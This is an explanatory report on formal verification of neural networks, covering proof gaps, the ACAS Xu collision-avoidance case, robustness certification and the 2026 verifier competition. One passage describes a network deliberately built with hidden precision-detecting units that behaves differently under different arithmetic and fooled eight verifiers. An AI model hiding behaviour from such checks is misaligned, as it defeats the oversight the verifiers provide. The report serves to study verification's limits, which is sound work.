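# Formal verification of neural networks and AI agents: what it proves, where it stops, and how it bears on decisions to deploy

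## What a proof about an AI system says

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a written requirement in every case the proof covers. Engineers have long used it on computer chips, operating systems and network protocols. Over roughly the past decade, researchers have extended it to neural networks (the trained programs behind modern AI) and to the ordinary software around them.

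The usual alternative to proof is testing, which means running the system on some inputs and checking the outputs. Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, showed how few cases testing can cover, using the example of a computer at his university with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2^54 possible pairs, and at some tens of microseconds per multiplication, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform almost none of the possible multiplications in its working life, yet its users wanted every one to be right because nobody knew in advance which ones would come up. Dijkstra concluded that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that none are left. Covering every case requires reasoning from how the system is built.

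Testing supports a weaker claim than proof does. Suppose a team tests a system on 10,000 inputs drawn at random from those it will receive in use, and sees no failures. The team can then say, with 95% confidence, that the system fails on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 such inputs. This is a statistical guarantee, which limits how often failure occurs for a stated distribution of inputs, at a stated confidence. A universal guarantee covers every case in a stated set, however rare. The difference matters a great deal when an attacker is looking for rare failures, because the attacker does not pick inputs at random.

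### System, specification, verifier

A proof needs a description of the system, a specification and a verifier. The specification is the requirement, written in mathematics or logic. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) gives the traditional shorthand, M ⊨ P, for "system M satisfies property P". Where the environment matters, engineers describe it too, and the claim becomes that M satisfies P as long as the environment behaves as described. The verifier is a program that searches for a proof of the claim or a counterexample, which is a specific input or run that violates the specification.

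Most specifications for neural networks require the output to meet one condition whenever the input meets another. For example, a collision-avoidance network must never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and closing. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) writes this form as an implication.

A verifier can return "true", "false" or "unknown" for a property. It is sound if it never returns "true" for a property that is false, and complete if, given enough time, it always returns "true" or "false". A sound verifier can still be useless, for example if it always returns "unknown".

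The networks are long calculations whose constants come from training. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its learned weights, adds them up, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum z. The function most common in verification is ReLU, which returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Because ReLU bends at zero, the network is linear only within separate regions of its input space, and there can be an enormous number of regions. This makes the network harder to check than the single linear formula it would be without the bend.

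A language model is a very large network that uses other operations besides ReLU. It takes a text and computes how likely each word or piece of a word is to come next. A program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again. To make an agent, developers add another program that connects the model to tools. When the model's output contains a command, for example to open a file, that program carries it out, adds the result to the text and runs the model again.

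### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each anywhere between −1 and 1, and two ReLU units:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

y = h1 + h2

The specification y ≤ 3 is true, because the maximum of y is 2. If both sums are positive, x2 cancels and y = 2·x1, which is at most 2. If only one sum is positive, y equals that sum, which is also at most 2. If neither is positive, y is 0.

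A verifier can attempt the proof with interval arithmetic, which tracks only the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity through the network. Both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 lie between −2 and 2. ReLU replaces negative values with 0, so h1 and h2 each lie between 0 and 2, and the computed range for y is 0 to 4. Because the upper bound is greater than 3, the verifier has to return "unknown".

The bound of 4 is correct because y never exceeds it. But y cannot reach 4, because h1 and h2 would both have to be 2, and h1 is 2 only when x2 is 1, while h2 is 2 only when x2 is −1. Interval arithmetic misses this because it tracks each range separately and ignores that h1 and h2 both depend on x2. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) calls this the dependency problem. The method is sound but incomplete, and here it fails to prove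 a property that is true, so a result of "unknown" is not evidence against the network.

One remedy is to cut the range of x2 at zero and run the same arithmetic on each half.

| Range of x2 | h1 at most | h2 at most | Bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 0 to 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| −1 to 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The two halves together cover every input, y is at most 3 in both, and the proof is complete.

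Splitting the range of x2 took two runs instead of one, and tighter bounds take many more. If the pieces of x2's range have width w, the bound is 2 + w, so proving y ≤ 2.5 takes four pieces and proving y ≤ 2.01 takes two hundred. No finite number of pieces proves y ≤ 2, although that is also true. This example splits only one input, whereas halving the range of every pixel in a 28-by-28 image of a digit would give 2^784 pieces.

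A remedy that takes less computation is to keep some of the link. Between −2 and 2, the straight line (z + 2)/2 never falls below ReLU(z). Replacing each unit with that line and adding the two gives y ≤ (x1 + x2 + 2)/2 + (x1 − x2 + 2)/2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3. The x2 terms cancel, and no split is necessary. Many current tools use similar methods. According to *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026), plain interval bounds are the fastest and least precise of the family, and tools that propagate bounds through the layers have won every recent edition of the field's annual competition. These tools can still fail to prove tighter claims. For example, the line above cannot prove y ≤ 2.5 without a split.

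A verifier can also split on the units instead of the inputs, as Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) do in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*. One case assumes that the sum entering a given ReLU is positive, the other that it is not, and in either case the ReLU is linear. For the small network, the machine repeats the hand proof, with four linear cases and an exact answer of 2. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes the general scheme, branch and bound, as divide and conquer. It splits the problem, passes each part to a fast approximate verifier, and splits again where the answer is still unclear.

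With k undecided units there can be 2^k cases. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) states that a sound method that makes a fixed number of passes through the network is fast but may give loose bounds, while any complete method must, in the worst case, take time that grows exponentially with the number of ReLU units it has to resolve. Better engineering will not remove that worst case because the problem is NP-complete, as *Theoretical Barriers in Neural Network Verification* explains. A method that was fast on every network could also quickly solve a huge class of problems that most computer scientists believe to be hard. Verification is often faster in practice because, for a given range of inputs, only a small share of the units in most networks can switch between on and off, and only those need splitting.

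### What the proof takes on trust

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A "true" result is harder to check because it means the search found no counterexample in any case, and verifiers are large programs tuned for speed. The trusted base is everything that must be right for a proof to hold in practice but that the proof does not check. Cordeiro and colleagues recommend shrinking it by having the verifier record its proof steps in a certificate that a much simpler program can check, so that the result depends on that program being correct instead of the verifier.

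The operating-system kernel seL4 has the best-documented trusted base. A kernel is the core program that controls a computer's memory and devices, and seL4 has a machine-checked proof that reaches down to the binary code on some processors. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what must still be trusted, including about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code in the ARM version, about 1,200 lines that run while the machine starts up, and hardware that works as its manual describes. The list is short compared with having to trust the whole kernel, but the proof still depends on these assumptions.

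Sometimes an item on such a list turns out to be wrong. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a text-handling function in Lean, a widely used program for writing and checking proofs, whose compiled code did not match its logical definition. By the definition, a slice taken from an extremely distant position in a text is empty, but the compiled code returned the whole text. A proof that used both could show that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and any statement, including Fermat's theorem, follows from that contradiction. The kernel, the small core of Lean that checks proofs, was not at fault, because the invalid proof used an option that makes Lean trust the compiler too. Lean shows that this option was used when someone asks for the proof's list of axioms, but a person told only that the proof had been checked would have had no reason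 to ask. The Lean team fixed the fault within five days.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of a file-compression program that ten AI agents had written in Lean and proved correct. The tester removed the proofs and had another agent, running Anthropic's Claude, try to break the program. The agent launched 16 fuzzers, tools that feed software malformed inputs, and they made more than 105 million runs in about 19 hours. They found no memory errors in the verified code, but they found a serious one in the runtime, the C++ code beneath every Lean program. A 156-byte file with an absurd size in its header could trigger it. They also found a crash in the part of the program that reads archive files, which no proof covered.

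### Three gaps

A correct proof on a sound trusted base can still concern the wrong thing. There are three ways for that to happen.

The specification gap is the difference between a written requirement and what people need. If a shopkeeper orders an alarm that sounds whenever the door opens at night, the alarm can meet that requirement and still miss a burglar who comes in through the window. As seL4's developers put it, formal proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". For example, one of the main theorems about the Lean compression program is that compressing a file of less than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. That theorem alone would also hold for a program that left every file unchanged.

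With learned systems, this gap is wide from the start. An automatic emergency brake, for example, has a camera, a network that detects vehicles and pedestrians, and a controller that applies the brakes. Engineers use a network because nobody can write down in logic which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. They have a finite set of labelled photographs, but a specification has to cover every possible image, and a colour image of 1000 by 600 pixels can take 256^1,800,000 different values. So researchers often prove a related property that they can write down, most commonly local robustness, which means that the network's answer stays the same for every input within a set distance of a given input. Local robustness is worth having, but a network can have it and still give the same wrong answer for the original photograph and every image within that distance.

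Engineers can get around this by specifying the whole car's behavior instead of the network's. They require the car to keep a minimum distance from any object, then work backwards to what the network has to get right. The distance requirement is much easier to state, but proving it needs a model of the road.

The second gap, the model gap, is the difference between the world described in the proof and the world in which the system runs. If the model is wrong, a valid proof can lead to a false conclusion about the real system. The gap can be small for a traditional program such as a printer driver, which interacts with the outside world only through a fixed, documented interface. A self-driving car meets an unknown number of other road users through imperfect sensors. If the model allows other drivers to do anything, a crash is always possible, and the verifier will return counterexamples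 that would not occur on a real road. If the model restricts what drivers do, the proof holds only where real drivers keep to those restrictions. Assigning probabilities to their behavior helps to the extent that those probabilities have been measured well. Some systems also keep learning after release, so the proof applies to the network as it was before it changed.

The third gap, the implementation gap, is a difference between the system described in the proof and the code and hardware that run. Verifiers usually reason about networks using exact real numbers, but computers round. In standard double-precision arithmetic, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 can come out as 0, while the same terms in the order 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 give the correct answer, 1. Many tools also check a translated copy of the network instead of the file that is deployed. *TorchLean* (2026) warns that a proof can then hold for one version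 of the network while the deployed system runs another.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used rounding to attack neural network verifiers. They took a network that reads handwritten digits and added a few units that detect the precision of the computer's arithmetic. The altered network classified 98.11% of test images correctly at one precision and 0.11% at the other. None of the eight verifiers they tried detected the problem. A difference that large requires a malicious builder, and the paper notes that a verifier stays sound if it follows the exact order, precision and rounding of the deployed calculation. That requires knowing the deployment in detail, and on graphics processors running many sums in parallel, the order can vary from run to run.

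The most direct evidence of how much damage such gaps do in practice comes from ordinary software. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems that run across several computers and have machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs, of which 11 were in the thin layer of code connecting the proved part to the network and the disk, three were in the verification tools and two were in specifications. One system used an algorithm that requires a reliable network but sent its updates by a method that can lose or duplicate them, so a user could see the reply to a message and then an older version of the message itself. They found no bugs in the protocols that the proofs covered, despite more than eight months of work that included a deliberate search for protocol bugs.

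Three research prototypes are a small sample, but they show the same pattern as the compression program. The proved part held, and the problems came from what the proof left out. In those systems, that amounted to a few hundred lines that a careful engineer could test. For a network that reads camera images, or an agent with access to a company's files, it includes the meaning of "pedestrian" or "harm" and the behaviour of everyone the system will meet. Whoever approves such a system may well have a valid proof and a fair idea of what it omits, and must still decide how much that proof should affect the decision to deploy.

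## Neural networks that tell aircraft how to avoid a collision

Large commercial aircraft must carry TCAS, a system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft and tells them how to avoid a collision. ACAS X is a family of systems meant to succeed it. The version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, tells the aircraft carrying it when to turn away from another aircraft, called the intruder. A neural-network version of ACAS Xu has been a standard test case for verifiers since 2017.

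The designers of ACAS X worked out in advance which advisory is best in each situation and stored the answers in a lookup table. *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) reports that the full table for ACAS Xu would take hundreds of gigabytes, and that a coarser version still takes 2 GB. A current flight management computer has 512 MB of memory, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026). So researchers trained neural networks to imitate the table. The networks need less than 3 MB, and *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) reports that they reduce storage by a factor of 1,000 with comparable performance in simulation.

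The system has seven inputs: the distance to the intruder, its bearing, its heading relative to the aircraft's own, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they are no longer separated vertically, and the previous advisory. It chooses among five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3 degrees per second. The designers trained 45 networks, one for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost. Each network takes the other five inputs, passes them through six layers of 50 ReLU units, and gives each advisory a score. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

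Earlier versions of the system were tested in 1.5 million simulated encounters. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued that this was not enough for neural networks, because their inputs vary continuously. They built a verifier for these networks.

### How Reluplex works

Reluplex checks whether the network always advises a turn when an intruder is straight ahead. It searches for a counterexample, which would be an input with the intruder straight ahead for which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score and is therefore the network's advice.

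The search extends the simplex method, a standard way to find numbers that satisfy a set of linear equations and stay within given bounds. Simplex starts with values that satisfy the equations but may break some bounds. It picks a variable that is out of bounds, moves it back, recalculates the variables that depend on it, and repeats. If a variable is out of bounds and no other variable in its equation has room to move in a helpful direction, the problem has no solution.

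Simplex cannot handle ReLU units, and splitting all 300 of them into their linear cases could produce 2^300 combinations. Reluplex instead gives each unit two variables, one for its input sum and one for its output, and temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU function. It corrects a violation much as simplex corrects a variable that is out of bounds, by changing one of the two values to fit the other.

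Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input x, two units h1 = ReLU(x) and h2 = ReLU(−x), and an output y = h1 + h2. They ask whether y can be between 0.5 and 1 when x is between 0 and 1.

1. Every variable starts at 0. That is too low for y, so Reluplex raises y to 0.5.
2. Now y no longer equals h1 + h2, so it raises h1 to 0.5.
3. The sum entering the first unit is still 0, which does not match an h1 of 0.5. It raises that sum to 0.5.
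4. That sum is x, so x must be 0.5 too. The sum entering the second unit becomes −0.5, which agrees with h2 = 0.

Everything now matches, and x = 0.5 is the answer. Reluplex did not have to split any unit into cases.

On the aircraft networks, Reluplex split a unit only after repairing it five times. Each split narrows the possible range of other units, and Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the units settled the rest. They compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries, allowing four hours for each. Reluplex answered all eight, taking at most 93 seconds per query, while no other solver answered more than three.

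The program used ordinary rounded arithmetic for speed. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error grew too large. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness, so rounding errors could invalidate their proofs, a weakness that Szász and colleagues later exploited in other verifiers.

### Why the problem is NP-complete

Katz and colleagues also gave a proof that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The harder half turns 3-SAT, a known hard problem, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to set each letter to true or false so that every clause is true.

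The network has one input per letter, with 1 for true and 0 for false. It computes "not A" as 1 − A. For a clause with terms q1, q2 and q3 it computes

1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3),

which is 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The output adds up the clauses. With n clauses, the output can reach n only if some setting of the letters makes every clause true. A fast verifier for all networks would therefore be a fast solver for all 3-SAT puzzles.

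The difficulty is that a network also accepts inputs between 0 and 1. Take the two clauses "A or A or A" and "not A or not A or not A", which cannot both be true. At A = ½ the terms of each clause add up to 1.5, both clauses come out as 1, and the network "solves" an impossible puzzle. Katz and colleagues added a small component that was supposed to allow only values very close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, showed that it lets through everything from 0 to 1. Their replacement computes

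ReLU(½ − A) + ReLU(A − ½) − ½

and requires the result to be 0, which happens only when A is exactly 0 or 1.

The other half of the proof has to show that a "yes" answer can be checked quickly with the right hint. Katz and colleagues used the input as the hint, but gave no argument that it can always be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list of which units are on or off. With that list fixed, only linear equations and inequalities remain, which can be solved quickly. The theorem is still true, although its first published proof had gaps in both halves. Sälzer and Lange also showed that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with a single layer.

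### What the ten properties showed

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of the aircraft networks. The third covers an intruder that is straight ahead and approaching:

- distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet
- bearing within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of straight ahead
- heading within about 2.4 degrees of directly opposite
- own speed at least 980 feet per second, intruder's at least 960.

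In all these cases, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks to which the property applies, in a total of just under eight hours.

The eighth property covers the network used when the aircraft are 100 seconds from losing vertical separation and the last advisory was "weak left". The intruder is up to 60,760 feet away, behind and to the right, on nearly the same heading, and both aircraft fly at 600 to 1,200 feet per second. The network should advise either "clear of conflict" or "weak left". After about 11 hours, Reluplex found an input for which the network gives a different advisory. Simulations had already suggested that the network disagreed with the table here, and the developers planned to retrain it.

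A counterexample can result from a wrong specification rather than a faulty network, as happened with the second property. This property requires that "clear of conflict" never has the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested, but the developers judged the behavior acceptable because the networks are meant to favour repeating their previous advisory.

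Some of the original checks took seconds and others took days. Tools in the 2026 verification competition, which the next section covers, had 116 seconds for each of 186 checks on these networks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

All ten properties are open-loop, meaning that each concerns one output of one network. Proving such a property can do little to show that the aircraft are safe, as the third illustrates. Two aircraft closing at 1,940 feet per second or more cover 1,800 feet in less than a second, and in that time a strong turn moves an aircraft sideways by little more than 20 feet. So even when the network gives the required advisory, as proved, two aircraft at the same altitude still pass well within 500 feet of each other, which counts as a near mid-air collision.

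### Whether the aircraft stay apart

A closed-loop check follows the whole encounter. The network gives an advisory, the aircraft turns, the geometry changes, and a second later the system gives another advisory, possibly from a different network. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) gave an early closed-loop proof for simplified open-source systems modelled on early versions of ACAS X. In the horizontal system, both aircraft had fixed speeds. *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance* (Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) checked the ACAS Xu networks themselves, but varied the positions by only a few hundred feet around particular test cases.

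In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) made two changes to the usual approach, aiming to cover the full range of speeds and angles.

The first was state quantisation. Before the network runs, the system rounds the positions, speeds and headings to a grid, at first with steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. Every situation in the same grid cell then gets the same advisory, so one run of the network per cell is enough to check them all. The method requires no analysis of the network's layers, so it works for a network of any size or type. But it works only with a small number of inputs, because each one multiplies the number of cells.

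The second was to search backwards. Bak and Tran began with every possible near-collision, defined as less than 500 feet of horizontal distance and no vertical separation, and divided them into 1,267,200 groups. For each group, they calculated exactly where the two aircraft could have been one second earlier. They kept only the cells in which the network would have given the advisory that leads to the near-collision, then went back another second. If a chain of these backward steps runs out of earlier states, it is harmless. If it reaches a point where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range, then an ordinary encounter can end in a near-collision.

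A collision found this way occurs in the rounded system but may not occur in the original. Bak and Tran therefore replayed each one on the original networks without rounding. If the aircraft missed each other in the replay, they halved one of the grid steps and searched again. They proved that this process always ends, either with a proof that the rounded system is safe or with a real collision in the original system.

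They gave the system every advantage:

- its sensors are perfect
- the aircraft follows each advisory exactly and at once
- both aircraft keep a constant speed
- the intruder flies in a straight line.

A real system would face much worse conditions. But under these assumptions a failure is more informative, because a slow response or a bad sensor reading can't have caused it.

The search usually found a collision in the original system within a minute. In one case, the aircraft flies at 114 feet per second and the intruder comes up from behind at 1,100 feet per second, starting 61,462 feet away. For seven seconds the advisory is "clear of conflict". At 54,540 feet, the system orders a weak right turn, then keeps ordering right turns, some of them strong, until the aircraft has turned almost 90 degrees and the intruder is 253.5 feet away. The starting positions and speeds show that the two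 would have passed about 4,000 feet apart without any turn, so the system's advisories caused the near-collision.

The four encounters that Bak and Tran describe in detail fail in different ways.

| Own speed (ft/s) | Intruder's speed (ft/s) | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | The system orders a turn as soon as the intruder is in range, but the aircraft is too slow to get clear |
| 114 | 1,100 | The system turns the aircraft back into the intruder's path |
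| 964 | 1,198 | The system keeps ordering right turns in the last few seconds |
| 111 | 390 | The advisory flips from weak left to strong right just before the collision |

In the last case, the flip comes when the intruder passes directly behind the aircraft and the angle given to the network jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. This is the largest possible change in that input, though the physical situation has barely changed. Bak and Tran think this jump is the likely cause of the flip.

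### How much was proved safe

Many of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried the proof again with a higher speed for the aircraft itself. The proof succeeded for speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second with a finer grid, covering 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. It failed for speeds of 950 to 1,000 feet per second, and they found a real collision at 964.

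This result is narrow. A speed of 1,000 feet per second is about 680 miles per hour, faster than airliners normally cruise. The proof also holds only for the rounded system, so anyone relying on it would have to fly the networks with the rounding included. Bak and Tran checked for collisions only once a second, but two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,200 feet per second each can cross the whole 1,000-foot danger zone between checks, in under half a second. They note that widening the starting sets would fix this, but they left that out to keep the presentation simple.

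More simulation would have found only some of the same problems. Bak and Tran ran a hundred batches of 1.5 million random encounters each, under the same favourable assumptions. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 near-collisions on average. With a changing altitude difference, there were only about seven in all 150 million runs. The system's own aircraft never flew faster than 453 feet per second in the simulated near-collisions, whereas the backward search found cases at 882 and 964. The designers' own simulations had also produced near-collisions, with a probability of about 1 in 10,000, but those simulations included sensor noise and imperfect control, so nobody could tell whether the networks were to blame until the formal analysis was done.

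The networks are a compressed version of an early prototype. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) explains that the controller the aviation standards group developed uses the lookup tables, and that the 45 networks are an alternative design. The counterexamples therefore don't show that drones are flying with this fault. They also don't show that compression caused the failure in every case. The first encounter in the table above looks like a limit on the system's range, which a perfect copy of the lookup table might share.

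The networks could even reduce collisions overall. Designers usually judge such systems by comparing the number of near-collisions with and without them over many simulated encounters, and a system can do well on that measure while causing some collisions that would not otherwise have happened. Regulators have to decide whether that is acceptable, and they can hardly decide well if they have seen only the results for the ten open-loop properties, most of which passed.

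### Closed-loop work since then

The counterexamples rule out a safety proof for the original networks over their full range. The remaining question is which encounters are safe without rounding, and progress on it has been slow. In 2023 Sheikhi and Bak published eight closed-loop test problems of increasing difficulty. They judged the hardest, in which all the speeds, distances and headings can vary, to be beyond the tools of the time. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 closed-loop competition, which had four tools and 12 problems. One problem used a related system for vertical manoeuvres, with nine networks of 100 units each, a third of the size of those in ACAS Xu. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, two of whom also worked on Reluplex, write in *Closing the Loop* (2026) that the best closed-loop tools still cannot handle the network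 sizes and physics of real autonomous systems.

One promising approach uses open-loop verifiers but chooses more carefully which property to check. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, start from a control rule proved safe for unlimited time from the physics alone. For a car following another, the rule gives the safe accelerations at each distance and speed. They turn the rule into a requirement on a single output of the network and check it for every relevant input. If the network always meets the requirement, the safety proof also applies to the network and vehicle together. For a vertical collision-avoidance system, they proved safety for unlimited time in some scenarios and, in the unsafe ones, listed every region that contains counterexamples.

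Christensen and colleagues return to the networks' original purpose of saving memory. They run a network on every point of the table's grid and store each point where its advisory differs from the table's in a small table of exceptions, which the system consults first. Their networks match the full table at no fewer than 97% of the points, and the stored exceptions cover the rest. The combination fits in current avionics memory and agrees with the full table at every grid point, at least for the two simplified systems they tested, whose tables are up to 10,000 times smaller than the real ones. In this design the full table is the specification, so the new system will also mishandle any encounter that the table handles badly.

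## Image classifiers proved stable under small changes

The usual specification for an image classifier is local robustness. Write N(x) for the class that the network gives to image x. The network is locally robust at x, within distance ε, if

N(x′) = N(x) for every image x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i.

xᵢ is one of the numbers that make up the image. Each pixel has three, for red, green and blue, and image files usually store each as a whole number from 0 to 255. With an ε of 8/255, each value can change by at most 8, about 3% of the range, so a value of 128 can become anything from 120 to 136. On a photograph, the changes look like faint grain that few people would notice without the original beside it.

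Random testing covers almost none of the images within that distance. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 colour values. With up to 17 choices for each value, a single photograph can have about 10^3,780 images within 8/255 of it. An attacker can find errors much more effectively than random testing by calculating which way to change each pixel to raise the score of a wrong class.

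### How the leading verifier works

The verifier α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, won the field's annual competition in 2026. It also won in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The verifier works with the original class's lead, which is its score minus a rival class's score. If the lead stays above zero for every allowed image and every rival, the network is locally robust.

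To find a lower bound on the lead, the verifier works backwards from the output to the pixels. It replaces each undecided ReLU unit with a straight line, using a line below the ReLU where the unit adds to the lead and a line above it where the unit subtracts. After the last replacement, the bound is a linear formula in the colour values. The verifier minimises it by setting each value to whichever end of its range makes the result smaller.

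The line below the ReLU leaves a choice. If a unit's sum z can be negative or positive, the line a·z never rises above ReLU(z) for any slope a from 0 to 1. Suppose the lead is ReLU(z) − z/2 + 0.5, with z between −2 and 2. Its true minimum is 0.5, but the bound depends on the slope:

| Slope | Lower bound on the lead | Its minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −z/2 + 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | z/2 + 0.5 | −0.5 |
| ½ | 0.5 | 0.5 |

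The verifier can prove the property only with a slope near ½. Every slope gives a valid bound, so the verifier can search for good slopes by gradient ascent, which is similar to the method used to train networks, and the result is sound whenever the search stops. The α in the tool's name refers to these slopes.

If the best slopes still leave the bound below zero, the verifier splits on a unit, creating one branch for each sign of the unit's sum. The sum usually depends on many pixels, so assuming its sign does not narrow the range of any one of them, and the verifier has to use the assumption another way. Suppose a branch assumes that x1 + x2 is at least 0, both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the lead is x1 + x2 + 0.5. From the ranges alone, the lead could be as low as −1.5. But within this branch, subtracting β·(x1 + x2) for any β of 0 or more can only lower the lead, so a lower bound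 on the result is also a lower bound on the lead. With β = 1, the result is 0.5, so the lead is positive and the branch is finished. The verifier tunes the β values alongside the slopes.

These steps are large matrix calculations, much like those that run the network, so a graphics processor can work on many branches at once. The developers have also added constraints that rule out impossible combinations of units, and bounding lines for functions other than ReLU. A 2025 addition discards parts of a branch that are already proved. Kaulen and colleagues report that it cut the running time by more than half on one controller-stability problem.

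### Guarantees from noisy copies

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network's layers altogether. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave the standard version in 2019. The program makes many copies of an image, adds random Gaussian noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common answer. If that answer has a share p of the vote, with p above one half, then no change to the image smaller than

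R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the majority. Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.64. This is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and on a CIFAR-10 image it corresponds to moving every colour value by about 3 steps out of 255.

The theorem is exact, but nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network. Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image and accepted a 0.1% chance of error, so the guarantee is statistical. It applies only to the smoothed classifier, which is the network together with the noise and the vote. It doesn't cover the original network run once per image, which is how most products use it. More noise increases R for a given p but makes the images harder to recognise. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) is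 one attempt to avoid using the same noise level for every image.

Recent work reports much higher figures. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) measures distance by adding up the changes to all colour values, with each value scaled from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, its method has a certified accuracy of 86.1% at a distance of 0.5 and 81.0% at 3, compared with 69.8% and 29.2% for the best earlier method in its comparison. It also certifies images nearly ten times as fast. The method treats the network as approximately linear around each image instead of relying on samples alone, so its certificates depend on how accurate that approximation is. The figures are also weak evidence of robustness at 8/255, because a total change of 3 is enough to take three colour values from 0 to 255, whereas moving all 3,072 of them by 8 steps gives a total of 96.

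### The 2026 competition

The main track of VNN-COMP 2026 had 13 tools, 24 sets of problems and 3,373 checks. The organisers ran the tools on rented computers of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, a wrong answer lost 150, and a timeout or an answer of "unknown" scored nothing. The best tool on each set of problems received 100, and the others received a proportional score. Ladner and colleagues report the results below. Wrong answers include counterexamples that a tool reported but did not properly supply.

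| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 | 2,344.0 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 | 2,278.6 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 | 1,813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 | 1,725.5 |
| NNV | 1,028 | 963 | 0 | 1,149.5 |
| CORA | 878 | 898 | 1 | 1,055.5 |
| Bright | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 | 1,000.5 |
| n2v | 632 | 1,045 | 0 | 984.5 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 14 | 665.3 |
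| ACT | 799 | 759 | 10 | 650.3 |
| nnenum | 683 | 695 | 58 | 489.3 |
| SobolBox | 204 | 355 | 2 | 450.8 |
| Agate | 254 | 0 | 955 | 0 |

The winner settled 94% of the checks, and Vibecheck came a close second. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, who also worked on the search for aircraft collisions described earlier, built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which wrote most of it. The tool combines mostly known techniques with a branch-and-bound solver that may be new. It beat tools that research groups had been developing for years, and the organisers found no errors in its results.

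That clean record is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody knows the right answer to most of the problems in advance. When two tools disagree, the one that claims a counterexample has to produce it, and if it can't, the "proved" answer stands. A false proof therefore goes unpenalised unless another tool finds the counterexample or the organisers know the answer. ACT, which came tenth overall, claimed proofs for all 200 checks on vision transformers, while the winner claimed 123. ACT may have a better method for transformers, or some of its 77 extra proofs may be false, and the scoring can't show which. The people who proposed the transformer problems had filtered out most images with known counterexamples, and they warn that the problems may not expose unsound tools as a result.

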